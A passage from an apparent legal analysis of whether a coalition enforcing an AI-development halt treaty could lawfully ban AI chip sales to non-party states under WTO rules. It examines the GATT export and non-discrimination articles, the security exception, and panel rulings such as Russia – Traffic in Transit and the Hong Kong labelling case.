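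Jaffe thinks this qualification might keep the American chip controls from being found in breach. It would help a halt coalition only if the security exception, or another exception, already covered the refusal to sell. Even then, the treaty's technical agency would need published criteria for granting and refusing sales. If the agency could waive the presumption of denial for one buyer but not another without giving reasons, that discretion might itself be a breach.

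### Unequal restrictions under Article XIII

Article XIII, titled "Non-discriminatory Administration of Quantitative Restrictions" in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, bars a member from restricting exports of a product to another member unless it similarly restricts exports of the like product to all third countries. The suppliers would ban chip sales to Country A while allowing sales of identical chips to treaty parties, so Country A would need to prove little else to establish a breach of Article XIII.

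A panel hearing Country A's complaint might not rule on Articles I and XIII if it had already found a breach of Article XI. In the Japanese chip case, the GATT panel found a breach of Article XI that did not depend on discrimination, so it considered any discrimination "no longer legally relevant" and declined to rule on Article I.

Article XI allows temporary export restrictions to relieve critical shortages of food or other essential products, and the suppliers might argue that AI chips are scarce and essential to them. Even if the shortage were genuine, Article XIII would require them to treat foreign buyers alike, so they could not make countries that had refused to sign the treaty bear all of it.

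### China's complaint about American chip controls

China has already challenged chip controls under most of these rules, in the dispute that the WTO numbers DS615. It requested consultations on 12 December 2022, two months after the United States announced its first broad controls on advanced chips. China's request, whose Spanish text is the WTO's *Estados Unidos* (2022), covers chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. It also attacks American controls on foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and rules that stop Americans from helping Chinese chip factories. China makes claims under four agreements:

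| Provision | China's claim |
|---|---|
| GATT Article I | The United States gives like products bound for other members an advantage that it denies to those bound for China |
| GATT Article XI | American export licences restrict sales to China |
| GATT Article X | The United States did not publish its rules promptly and does not administer them reasonably |
| Investment measures agreement, Article 2 | The controls are trade-related investment measures that breach GATT Article XI |
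| Intellectual property agreement, Article 28 | The controls stop patent owners from transferring and licensing their patents |
| Services agreement, Article VI | The United States administers its rules on services unreasonably and offers no impartial review |

The claim about publication has the most specific evidence. On 26 August 2022 the American government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence, with immediate effect, to export some of its chips to China, but it did not publish the general rule until October. Country A could bring a similar claim if the treaty's agency told companies to stop shipping before the suppliers published their bans.

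China's original claims under Articles I and XI take up only a sentence each. China revised the request in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and again on 10 January 2025. The most useful addition, which Jaffe describes, is direct evidence of unequal treatment. By 2025, China could point out that American officials presumed approval for exports to other countries but denial for exports to China. MIRI's draft would write the same contrast between parties and non-parties into the treaty, so Country A would not need to look for it in administrative practice.

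The United States accepted consultations in January 2023 while maintaining that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. It accepted Taiwan's request to join the talks but rejected Russia's, citing the invasion of Ukraine. In a letter to Taiwan's representative, US ambassador Pagán (2023) noted that Taiwan's semiconductor industry earned 26% of the industry's global revenue in 2021.

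China has not taken the case to a panel, although WTO rules let a complainant ask for one sixty days after requesting consultations. The Office of the US Trade Representative lists the dispute as "Pending" on its page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. The American rules have changed since China last added to its complaint, and the United States now allows the export of some chips it once withheld. DS615 shows which claims a well-resourced complainant would choose, but it has produced no ruling for Country A to cite.

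An earlier dispute between two of the suppliers in the test case also ended without a ruling. In 2019 South Korea complained about Japanese export controls on three products and their related technologies (DS590). Japan had stopped allowing bulk licences for shipments to Korea but still allowed them for other destinations, and South Korea argued that this breached both Article I and Article XI. It withdrew the complaint in March 2023. A government can later depart from what it argued as a complainant, but Country A would certainly cite South Korea's argument against it.

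### Is a breach a close call?

Jaffe concludes that the legality of the American controls is "a surprisingly close call", including whether they breach Articles I and XI at all, mainly because there is a lack of precedent. Czechoslovakia complained about American export licensing in 1949, but the other governments decided the case on security grounds without examining Article I, and no tribunal has since ruled on security-based export controls under either article. Governments have also coordinated such controls for as long as the GATT has existed, through CoCom and then Wassenaar, which suggests that they considered the controls legitimate.

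Jaffe also considers a narrower reading of Article XI, in which "export licences" would mean only the licences that governments use to allocate a quota. In China – Rare Earths, the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export quotas under Article XI. They challenged other conditions on exporters, such as minimum capital, under China's accession terms instead. They made no claim under Article I.

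Article XI lists quotas and licences separately and then adds "other measures", so its wording does not limit it to licences that enforce quotas. The Japanese chip case supports this reading, because the panel found a breach in the delay caused by price checks, not in the allocation of a fixed volume. The complainants' failure to invoke Article I in Rare Earths is weak evidence that it would not apply to a membership condition, since China's quotas limited total exports without favouring any foreign buyer and gave them little reason to invoke it.

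The lack of precedents is better evidence of governments' reluctance to sue than of what the articles mean. The European Community, for example, challenged the delays but chose not to challenge Japan's CoCom controls themselves. A government that expects the security exception to decide a case has little reason to spend years proving the breach. The exception is also evidence that security controls can breach the GATT. It expressly covers trade in arms and nuclear materials, and its drafters would have had little need to excuse restrictions on that trade if no other article forbade them.

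WTO guidance supports this reading. A 2012 decision by WTO members requires each government to notify the organization of all its quantitative restrictions and give a legal justification for each. The WTO's *How to notify Quantitative Restrictions (QR)* lists non-automatic export licences and any "prohibition except under defined conditions", which fairly describes the membership condition. It leaves out automatic import licences because they do not restrict trade.

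The suppliers could not defeat a claim of breach by showing that the halt treaty required the ban. Jaffe reports that, under WTO guidance, governments should also notify restrictions they adopt under outside treaties and justify them under a WTO provision. The guidance's examples include the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the convention on trade in endangered species. A WTO publication on export controls likewise treats the general and security exceptions as ways for members to keep such restrictions.

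None of this guidance binds a panel, and the WTO publication says only that some treaty-based controls "might be considered" quantitative restrictions. Jaffe knows of no American notification of the chip controls, and China has not complained about the omission. Still, the guidance agrees with the text of Article XI and with the cases on licensing, and an outright ban on selling chips to Country A would be an unusually clear breach. The outcome of a dispute over chip controls may well be uncertain, but mostly because of the security exception.

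### Cloud access and technology licences

A coalition that banned chip sales might also stop companies in non-parties from renting computing power over the internet. Country A would find this harder to challenge than the chip ban. The GATT protects goods "destined for" another member, but the most-favoured-nation rule in the services agreement protects other members' services and service suppliers. It therefore helps foreign sellers rather than customers, such as a company in Country A that wants to rent an American data centre. The services agreement also has no general ban on restricting exports.

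China's claim under Article VI of the services agreement concerns whether the United States administers its rules reasonably and impartially. Members have that duty only in sectors they have agreed to open. Even if China won, the United States might only have to make its procedures fairer, not end the ban.

Country A would have a stronger case if the coalition banned imports of its AI services, as MIRI suggests for countries that stay outside, because Country A's companies would then be the sellers. A supplier that banned those services but admitted similar ones from treaty parties would be favouring some foreign sellers over others. The most-favoured-nation rule for services forbids this unless the supplier has listed an exemption.

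The coalition might also forbid its companies to license chip designs to non-parties. China's patent claim rests on Article 28 of the intellectual property agreement, which gives a patent owner the right to transfer a patent and to conclude licensing contracts. Country A could make the same claim, but that right belongs to companies such as NVIDIA and ASML, and the article gives nobody a right to receive a licence. It also covers only patents, while much of the knowledge needed to make advanced chips is trade secrets and engineering experience.

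### What Country A must prove

Country A would have to prove a breach but not a financial loss, because WTO rules presume that a breach harms the complaining member. It might also be able to bring its case before a supplier refused an order. Jaffe explains that a member can challenge a rule "as such" if the rule requires officials to breach the GATT. The ban in the test case fits that description well because it leaves officials no choice. A presumption of denial leaves them some discretion, so Country A would have to show that refusal was the norm.

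Country A would also have to choose which WTO members to bring its complaint against. A panel judges what members do, and the halt treaty is not a member, so Country A would need to identify the law or practice by which each supplying member carries out the ban. If a chip designed by NVIDIA and made by TSMC would ship directly from Taiwan to Country A, the United States might argue that the restriction falls on Taiwan's exports, not its own. Taiwan applies the same ban in the test case, so Country A could avoid this argument by naming Taiwan as well.

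The claims differ considerably in strength:

| Claim | What Country A must prove | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Article XI, outright ban | A supplier forbids exports of the goods to Country A | Very strong |
| Article XI, licence with a presumption of denial | Officials can refuse or seriously delay a sale | Strong |
| Article XIII | The supplier lets the same goods go to other countries | Strong, but a panel may not reach it |
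| Article I | Treaty parties get an export permission that Country A is denied because of its government's policy | Strong, though untested for security controls |
| Services agreement, refusal of cloud access | The supplier breached a duty that protects customers, or administered its rules unfairly in a sector it had opened | Weak |
| Services agreement, ban on Country A's AI services | The supplier admits like services from treaty parties and has no listed exemption | Fairly strong |
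| Intellectual property agreement | The ban takes away a patent owner's right to license | Weak |

Country A should press its claim under Article I even if it is confident of winning under Article XI. Article XI does not forbid export taxes, so suppliers that lost only under that article could replace the ban with a prohibitive tax on chips for non-parties. Charging for access is plausible, since the United States began allowing some advanced chip sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee in January 2026, according to JD Supra. Article I covers export charges as well as bans, so a ruling under it would stop the suppliers from taxing chips sold to Country A while sending the same chips to treaty parties tax-free.

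## Who decides whether a security claim is valid

The membership condition almost certainly breaches the GATT, so the suppliers' defence would rest mainly on Article XXI. They would state that they consider refusing to sell chips necessary for their essential security. Every WTO panel that has ruled on the point has rejected the United States' view that panels may not review such a statement. Panels let a government judge what its security requires, but they decide for themselves whether one of the situations listed in Article XXI(b) exists.

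For almost seventy years, governments avoided asking a tribunal who decides whether a security claim is valid, according to *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, a scholarly note on one of the later cases. The panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) was the first to answer the question.

### Ukraine's complaint against Russia

After a change of government in February 2014, Ukraine chose economic integration with the European Union over a customs bloc that included Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia annexed Crimea, fighting began in eastern Ukraine, and several countries imposed sanctions on Russia, which responded by banning many of their food products. It also restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail. The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), describes three sets of restrictions:

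- **Detours.** From January 2016, goods travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan could enter Russia only through Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards. Russia extended the rule to goods for Kyrgyzstan that July.
- **Transit bans.** From July 2016, Russia closed these routes completely to goods on which it charged import duties and to products covered by its food ban. Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan could request an exemption, but Ukraine said that Russia had never granted one.
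- **Checkpoint rules.** From November 2014, Russia stopped banned plant and animal products from crossing its border with Belarus on their way to other countries.

Ukraine claimed that these measures breached GATT Article V (freedom of transit), Article X (publication and administration of trade rules), and the promises Russia had made on joining the WTO. Russia offered no defence on the substance. It invoked Article XXI(b)(iii), saying that an emergency in 2014 had threatened its essential security interests, and argued that the panel therefore had no jurisdiction to do more than record the invocation.

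The United States had imposed sanctions on Russia over the same events, but it supported Russia on this point. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction in the formal sense but argued that the dispute was "non-justiciable" because no legal criteria existed for judging what a state considers essential to its security.

The panel rejected both arguments but still ruled for Russia, finding no breach because Russia had met the requirements of the exception. It therefore made no recommendations. The panel added that Ukraine would have made out a case under Article V against the 2014 and 2016 measures if Russia had taken them in normal times. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* records that WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

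### What "which it considers" governs

WTO procedures contain special rules for some kinds of dispute but none for Article XXI, so the panel saw no procedural bar to examining Russia's defence (paragraphs 7.54–7.56 of its report). The wording of the exception determined whether Russia's own assertion settled the matter. Article XXI(b) protects action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and the panel saw three ways to read this (7.63). On the narrowest reading, a state judges for itself only whether its action is necessary. On the second, it also judges what its essential security interests are. On the widest, which Russia needed, it also judges whether one of the three situations listed in the exception exists.

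The panel conceded that the grammar allows the widest reading (7.65) but rejected it because of the list's purpose. The three subparagraphs limit a state's discretion to certain circumstances. If the state could also decide whether those circumstances exist, the limits would have no effect.

The panel found that the wording of each subparagraph also supported review by a tribunal. The first two cover action "relating to" nuclear materials or military supplies. The Appellate Body had already read "relating to" in Article XX as requiring a close and genuine link between means and ends, which a tribunal can assess (7.69). The third covers action "taken in time of" war or other emergency, and a tribunal can establish as fact whether there was a war and whether the action was taken during it (7.70–7.71). An emergency is harder to define, but the panel treated its existence as a question of fact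 too, because the article presents war as one example of an emergency.

The panel also considered the purpose of the WTO agreements, which is to make trade relations secure and predictable. It thought that purpose incompatible with letting a member's obligations depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will" of that member (7.79).

### What the drafting history showed

Article XXI began as an American proposal for the charter of an International Trade Organization, which was never created. The February 1947 draft listed the security exceptions with those for public morals and health, and it did not contain the words "which it considers".

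That July, the American delegation debated how much freedom to claim. According to Kenneth Vandevelde's research in the US archives, on which the panel relied, the War Department's representative wanted each state to be able to interpret the exception for itself, without being subject to the charter's dispute procedures. Others feared that foreign governments would abuse this power. One delegate said it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter". The opponents won a vote, and the delegation proposed a text close to today's Article XXI.

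When the negotiating committee discussed the security exception on 24 July, the Dutch delegate asked what an "emergency in international relations" was, and whether the Netherlands could protect its farmers because some peace treaties remained unsigned. The American delegate answered that an exception for anything relating to security "would permit anything under the sun", and that the drafters had tried to cover real security needs without sheltering ordinary protection for industry. When they wrote "emergency", they had in mind the two years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it strictly controlled its trade. The panel concluded that the drafters had struck a balance by giving states some latitude to decide what their security interests were and what was necessary to protect them, while using the list of circumstances to restrain abuse (7.98).

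The United States has fairly objected that a delegation's private papers are not negotiating history, since other governments never saw them and cannot have agreed to them. The public exchanges are better evidence, but less conclusive. Australia asked whether security measures would remain open to dispute settlement. The American delegate replied that nobody could claim that an action "not in conflict with the terms" of the exception violated the charter, although an injured country could still seek redress. The United States now cites this answer as proof that a tribunal may never find a breach, but the delegate did not say who would decide whether an action conflicted with those terms.

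### The tests

After deciding that it could review Russia's defence, the panel considered the security exception before the claims of breach, because it thought an emergency fundamentally changes the facts against which a measure must be judged (7.108–7.109). It then applied four tests.

The panel first asked whether there was an emergency, which it defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state" (7.76). Political and economic quarrels, however serious, qualify only if they give rise to military or defence interests or interests in maintaining law and public order (7.75).

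Russia was reluctant to describe its emergency. It asked a "hypothetical question" about a member whose neighbour suffers unrest and loses control of its border, sending refugees across, while other countries impose sanctions. It then pointed the panel to a passage in one of Ukraine's reports to the WTO that mentioned Crimea and the conflict in the east. The panel accepted this as enough to identify the situation (7.119). To decide whether the situation was an emergency, it relied on UN General Assembly resolutions, one of which recognised an armed conflict, and on other countries' sanctions, rather than on Russia's word (7.122). It considered the question of who was to blame irrelevant (7.121).

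Next came timing. Russia had introduced all its measures between November 2014 and July 2016, during the emergency, and that was sufficient (7.124).

The third test concerns the interests the state says it is protecting. The panel defined essential security interests as those relating to "the quintessential functions of the state", meaning protecting its territory and people from external threats and maintaining law and order at home (7.130). Each state generally decides what these interests are in its own circumstances (7.131), but it must do so in good faith and may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security (7.132–7.133). It must also explain them well enough to show they are genuine (7.134).

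The further an emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more specifically a state must explain its security interests, because they are less obvious (7.135). Russia had said very little, but the panel called its explanation "minimally satisfactory" because its emergency was close to the "hard core" of war (7.136–7.137).

Good faith also applies to the link between the measure and the security interests it is meant to protect. The panel asked only whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them for its security (7.138–7.139). Ukraine argued that Russia was really punishing it for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that the 2016 measures were a direct response to that agreement taking effect, but thought this was only part of the explanation. Ukraine's turn towards Europe was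 itself connected to the events that led to the emergency (7.141–7.142). Russia's defence therefore did not fail merely because it had a commercial motive as well as a security one.

Once a measure passes these tests, the state alone decides whether it is necessary (7.146). Under several of the general exceptions in Article XX, by contrast, a panel can ask whether the government could have achieved its aim with less harm to trade.

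### The American case

The fullest statement of the opposing view is the USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2022), which the Office of the US Trade Representative filed in a dispute with Hong Kong. In 2020 the United States had begun to require goods made in Hong Kong to carry the label "China", on the ground that Beijing had destroyed the territory's autonomy. The American position differs from the Russia panel's on almost every question except necessity:

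| Question | Who decides, according to the United States | Who decides, according to the Russia panel |
|---|---|---|
| Does a situation listed in Article XXI(b) exist? | The state | The panel |
| Did the state act during the war or emergency? | The state | The panel |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state | The state, in good faith and with adequate explanation |
| Does the measure protect them? | The state | The state, unless the link is implausible |
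| Is the measure necessary? | The state | The state |

The textual argument is strong. Several of the general exceptions in Article XX use "necessary", but none adds "which it considers". Article XX also begins with a ban on unjustifiable discrimination, which panels must enforce, and Article XXI has no such clause. The United States also points to the WTO's rules on complaints that allege harm without a breach. Those rules apply only where a party "considers" that it has suffered the harm and a panel "determines" that it has. Governments therefore knew how to subject a member's opinion to review, but did not do so in Article XXI.

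The United States argues from grammar that everything from "which it considers necessary" to the end of each subparagraph is a single relative clause. On this reading, the state considers a whole proposition, for example that this action, in this emergency, is necessary for its security. The sentence has no obvious point at which the state's judgment ends and a panel's begins. The United States complains that the Russia panel set this reading aside after four paragraphs in favour of what the panel called the "logical structure" of the provision.

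Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold security information, so a panel may never see the evidence that would justify a measure. This is a practical argument for deferring to the member's judgment.

The United States' main example of past practice is Czechoslovakia's complaint of 1949. The United States was licensing exports of scarce and militarily significant goods to Western European countries in its Marshall Plan aid programme, while controlling their export to Eastern European countries outside it. Czechoslovakia asked the other GATT governments to rule that this was a breach. Only Czechoslovakia voted in favour, while seventeen governments voted against and three abstained. Britain's delegate said that every country must be "the judge in the last resort" of its own security. The United States treats the outcome as an agreement among the parties on what Article XXI means.

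The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) makes the most direct case that ruling on security claims is futile. It argues that no government would withdraw a measure it believes essential to its security because three panellists disagreed. A ruling therefore cannot settle the dispute and only draws a trade body into political quarrels it cannot resolve. An injured member could still seek compensation without a finding of breach.

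### The replies

In December 2022, the panel in the Hong Kong case concluded that Article XXI(b) "is not entirely self-judging", because the words "which it considers" do not extend to the subparagraphs (WTO, 2022). It found no emergency serious enough to excuse the labelling rule. Panels hearing complaints about American steel and aluminium tariffs also rejected the self-judging reading that month. In 2020, a panel had applied the tests from the Russia case to the matching exception in the intellectual property agreement.

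Under the single-clause argument, the list of situations would still have little effect. The United States answers that the list guides governments in using their discretion. That gives the list some purpose, but the drafters could have provided guidance without writing three separate conditions, and the American delegate described the words about war and emergency to the committee as a limitation. The contrast with other WTO provisions also gives the argument only limited support. It shows that no panel may review what a state "considers", which the Russia panel accepted for necessity, but it does not show whether "considers" also covers the listed situations.

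The right to withhold information did not prevent the Russia panel from reaching a decision either. The panel used public evidence, and Russia won without disclosing anything secret.

The 1949 vote does not clearly support either side. The American delegate invoked the exception but also defended the controls. He refused to name the most strategic goods, but gave the value of licences approved for Czechoslovakia to show that the controls were selective and that Washington had not refused goods meant for peaceful use. Cuba's delegate said that the United States had justified its case. Some governments may therefore have voted as they did because they found the defence convincing, rather than because they thought they had no right to examine it.

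Other episodes suggest that governments did examine such claims. When the United States restricted dairy imports in 1951 under a law that referred to essential security interests and an existing emergency, Denmark and Canada saw little connection between cheese imports and national security. The United States admitted the breach, and the other governments authorised the Netherlands to limit imports of American flour in response. In 1970 Austria defended limits on imported penicillin as a way to keep a local supply for emergencies. A GATT group replied that other countries managed without such limits and Austria could too. This was a judgment about necessity, which even the Russia panel would have left to Austria.

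The Russia panel surveyed this record and found no common understanding of Article XXI (7.80). *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, covers much of the same history and also concludes that it does not support an entirely self-judging reading. The long absence of rulings proves little, because until 1989 a defending government could block the creation of a panel.

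Most of the third-party governments that argued the point in the Russia case took a middle position. Australia thought a panel should check whether a state really considered its action necessary and whether the action had a "sufficient nexus" to its security. Brazil argued that Russia had brought Article XXI before the panel by invoking it. Singapore came closest to the American view. It called the existence of an emergency "inherently subjective" and would have had the panel check only whether the state had acted in good faith and not capriciously.

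The American argument that events have best supported is that litigating security claims is futile. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*, a post on the IELP Blog, which is run by trade law specialists, reported that the United States appealed the Hong Kong and steel reports in January 2023. The Appellate Body cannot hear appeals, so members have not adopted those reports. This suggests that litigation against the United States is a waste of time, but it does not help a panel interpret Article XXI, and a supplier such as the Netherlands might well comply with a ruling that Washington would ignore.

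### The attempt to change the answer

WTO members can settle the question themselves by adopting an authoritative interpretation, which panels would have to follow. The United States announced in January 2023 that it would seek one, after telling other members that "it was a mistake to begin adjudicating national security at the WTO".

The United States proposed a text on 11 December 2024, according to Kanth (2024) in *WTO: US seeks to terminate litigation of disputes involving security exceptions*. Each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed situations existed. A panel would only note in its report that the member had invoked the exception. In exchange, the United States offered a fast route to compensation. The defending state would not contest that its measure had caused harm, and an arbitrator would calculate how far the injured state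 could raise its tariffs in return. The IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) supports this part of the plan but questions whether a government that invoked security so often was ready for all the arbitrations that might follow.

The Trump administration repeated the proposed interpretation in much the same wording in its March 2026 reform paper, but the section on security does not mention compensation. The IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asked whether the earlier offer was still open. The difference would be considerable for Country A, because under the 2024 plan it would give up any chance of a ruling against the chip ban but could expect something in return.

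An interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the members (125 of 166), so 42 could block it by withholding their votes. The WTO's founding agreement also forbids members to use interpretations to get around the stricter rules for amending a treaty, and opponents would argue that the American text rewrites Article XXI instead of explaining it. Members have never adopted an authoritative interpretation of any WTO provision, and many oppose deciding by vote. The South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026) lists a joint paper in which the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group defend consensus.

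The WTO ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended in impasse in late March 2026. Brazil and Türkiye had blocked an extension of the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, and the failure also stalled the wider reform agenda, according to the USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). The dispute was not about security, so it offers little evidence of how many members would support the American text. But Article XXI was left unchanged, and a panel hearing a case about chips would still have the Russia report as its main guide. Panels are not strictly bound by earlier reports, but they usually follow them unless they see good reason not to.

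### The two views applied to the suppliers

If the American view is right, the suppliers win as soon as they invoke Article XXI(b). The panel would note the invocation and make no finding about the chip ban, and Country A's friendliness and civilian data centres would not matter. The same rule would protect Country B if it cut off minerals that chipmakers need and called this a security measure. The suppliers could not get a ruling that it was plain retaliation.

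Some suppliers might not make this argument. In the Russia case, the European Union argued, much as Ukraine did, that panels, not members, should interpret the term "essential security interests". Country A would quote that position if the Union had to defend a Dutch ban on selling lithography machines.

Under the panels' approach, the suppliers must meet the tests, but some of Country A's best practical arguments would carry little weight. A panel applying Article XXI would not ask whether location tracking or contractual inspections could replace treaty membership, because the suppliers judge what is necessary. The link to security is also plausible, because Country A's chips could end up serving a foreign laboratory. Even MIRI's description of chip access as an incentive to join would weaken the suppliers' case only to a limited extent, because the Russia panel excused measures that responded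 directly to a trade agreement.

Explaining the interests at stake would be harder. Russia needed to say almost nothing because everyone knew about the fighting on its border. A danger from future AI systems is much further from armed conflict, so each supplier would have to explain in some detail how unmonitored chips in Country A threaten its own territory or people, and the Dutch government could not simply repeat the American explanation. The 1949 case helps the suppliers somewhat, because the United States was also treating countries differently according to whether they had joined a programme it led. But the United States told the other governments that it still licensed goods for peaceful use in Czechoslovakia, whereas the membership condition would deny Country A chips even for peaceful use.

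The suppliers' greatest difficulty would be showing that one of the listed situations exists, because their own judgment does not settle that question. Against Country B, they could point to hostile relations or a military customer. Neither applies to Country A, so they would have to persuade a panel that the danger of superintelligence is itself an emergency in international relations, and that the emergency had already begun when they stopped selling chips.

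## Whether the risk of superintelligence is an emergency in international relations

The suppliers would probably fail to persuade a panel that the danger of superintelligence is, by itself, an emergency in international relations. Panels have examined how far relations between states had deteriorated, and a danger can be enormous without damaging those relations. The suppliers would have a better argument if a race to build superintelligence had brought them into a crisis with Country B. That crisis might also excuse their refusal to supply Country A, but they would have to show how Country A's chips are connected to it.

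Three sets of rulings followed the Russian case, and the defending state proved an emergency in only one of them:

| Dispute | Alleged emergency | Did the panel find one? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) | Conflict with Ukraine | Yes (7.122–7.123) | Measures excused |
| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights (2020) | Break with Qatar | Yes (7.257) | One measure excused, one not |
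| US – Steel and Aluminium (2022) | Global excess capacity | No (7.148) | Tariffs not excused |
| US – Origin Marking (2022) | Hong Kong's loss of autonomy | No (7.358) | Labelling rule not excused |

### Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut diplomatic and consular relations with Qatar, stopped all trade and closed its land, sea and air ports. It accused Qatar of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt took similar action. That August a pirate broadcaster in Saudi Arabia called beoutQ began showing programmes that belonged to the Qatari sports channel beIN. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was preventing beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue, and that Saudi prosecutors would not act against the pirates.

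The case arose under the matching exception in the intellectual property agreement, and both governments accepted the Russia panel's tests. In the report, which Weiler and colleagues reprint in part, the panel found that an emergency had existed since the day of the break in diplomatic relations (7.257). States usually cut relations only as a last resort (7.260), and the UN Charter lists doing so among the measures the Security Council may order (7.261). The panel treated the accusations of terrorism as further evidence of a crisis, without deciding whether they were true (7.263). It gave little weight to the two countries' continued cooperation in some international bodies (7.266).

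Qatar objected that Saudi Arabia was using its own decision to cut ties as proof of the emergency that justified cutting them. Japan, a third party, called this "circular reasoning" (7.238). A halt coalition would face the same objection if it imposed sanctions on Country B and then cited them as evidence of an emergency. The panel partly avoided this problem by also relying on the accusations, the history of the quarrel and similar steps by other governments.

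The panel then considered the two Saudi measures separately. Keeping Saudi lawyers away from beIN was plausibly part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris (7.286). Refusing to prosecute beoutQ was not, because a prosecution would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with a Qatari (7.289). The piracy also hurt rights holders in other countries, and organisations such as UEFA, European football's governing body, had sent the Saudi authorities evidence themselves (7.290–7.291). The panel concluded that the refusal was too remote from the emergency for Saudi Arabia to have plausibly adopted it to protect its security (7.293).

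Even if the suppliers proved a crisis with Country B, they would therefore still have to link each measure to it, including the refusal to sell to Country A.

### The American steel and aluminium tariffs

In January 2018 the US Commerce Department concluded that imports were weakening the American steel and aluminium industries and so threatened national security. In March President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The target in the department's reports was to get American producers running at about 80% of capacity (Raja 2022, *Trade*).

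The president invited any country with a "security relationship" with the United States to negotiate an alternative. Argentina, Australia, Brazil and South Korea obtained exemptions, three of them with quotas, while the tariff on Turkish steel rose to 50%. A halt coalition would also offer better terms to governments that reached an agreement with it. In the complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, the panels (the same three people in each case) found that the exemptions breached the most-favoured-nation rule. They then considered whether an emergency excused the breaches.

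For most of the proceedings, the United States argued only that it had the right to decide this for itself. According to the IELP Blog, the United States said in its second written submission simply that public information about the tariffs most naturally fitted the wording on war and emergency. It argued more fully in its closing statement at the second hearing, in January 2021, that the American steel industry had reached a crucial point because global excess capacity was the highest in the industry's history. It cited statements by the G7, the OECD and a G20 forum on steel.

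The panels required a situation at least comparable in gravity to war (7.138–7.139). They classed the harm to American producers as a domestic matter. Excess capacity was an international problem, but the evidence showed governments discussing it and working on solutions, not tensions serious enough to affect the conduct of international relations (7.147–7.148). The WTO report in China's case notes, for example, that the OECD statement on the problem included an agreement "to enhance cooperation in the WTO and in other fora".

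This reasoning is a problem for a halt coalition, which would naturally rely on the same kind of evidence. The suppliers would cite summit declarations, scientists' warnings and the UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework, all of which show governments and experts trying to solve a problem together. The halt treaty is also an example of cooperation. A panel could accept that all these documents describe a real danger and still find no emergency in relations between states.

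The suppliers could distinguish the steel cases by the scale of the harm. Excess capacity threatened companies and jobs and, through them, the supply of metal for defence, whereas uncontrolled superintelligence could threaten whole populations. They could also point out that the panel in China's case ruled only "based on the evidence and arguments submitted". According to the IELP Blog, the United States might have won if it had argued the emergency more clearly and earlier.

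Another post, *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022), suggests that the United States would probably still have lost if it had named China, the Middle East or the war in Ukraine as the emergency and said it needed steel for that. A halt coalition could try a similar argument based on an existing war. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, from Norway's steel case, would help, because it argues that "taken in time of" describes the action and not the security interest, so the interest need not come from the war. But the Russia and Saudi panels asked whether the measure protected interests "arising out of the emergency", so a war unconnected with AI would do little to justify a chip ban.

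### The Hong Kong labelling rule

WTO's *United States* (2022), the panel report in the Hong Kong case, sets the most demanding test. The English text of the GATT refers to an "emergency in international relations", while the French and Spanish texts refer to grave international tension, and a French dictionary defines tension as the state of something that threatens to break. Reading the three official texts together, the panel required a situation of the utmost gravity, "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations (7.289–7.290). It described a scale running from friendly relations to a complete break (7.310). Most political tensions, even quite serious ones, would not be close enough to a break to qualify (7.311).

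Some of the panel's other conclusions would help a halt coalition:

- An emergency need not involve military interests, although the panel expected that it normally would (7.301). The Russia panel had thought that an emergency must give rise to interests in defence or public order.
- It need not be a quarrel between the two parties to the dispute (7.297, 7.307). The panel cited the American delegate's example from 1947, the war in Europe before the United States joined it.
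- A panel examines how badly relations have deteriorated, but not the merits of whatever caused the deterioration (7.308).

The United States lost even though its president had formally declared a national emergency over Hong Kong and called the situation an "unusual and extraordinary threat" (7.331). It had also suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and stopped training the territory's police. Twenty-one governments had signed a statement condemning attacks on press freedom there (7.345), and the European Union told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency (7.321).

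The panel accepted that other governments were highly concerned, but gave more weight to what had not changed. The United States and Hong Kong still had agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services, and trade continued largely as before (7.337, 7.354). Congress had expressly left import restrictions out of its sanctions (7.334). No government had cut diplomatic, consular or economic ties (7.357).

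*If I were an Appellate Body*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that the United States lost because it "did not do enough to fracture international relations". The criticism is fair. Saudi Arabia proved an emergency after cutting off almost all contact with its neighbour, while the United States, which changed a label and restricted a few areas of cooperation, failed to prove one. If later panels follow this test, a halt coalition that stops selling chips to Country B but otherwise trades normally will find it harder to prove an emergency than one that imposes a complete embargo, which would give governments a legal reason to escalate disputes.

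The suppliers could ask a panel to prefer the Russia panel's definition, which includes "heightened tension or crisis" and does not mention a breakdown. WTO members adopted that panel's report, but not the three later rulings. The Hong Kong panel described its own definition as only slightly different (7.315), but the difference could decide a case about a rivalry over AI.

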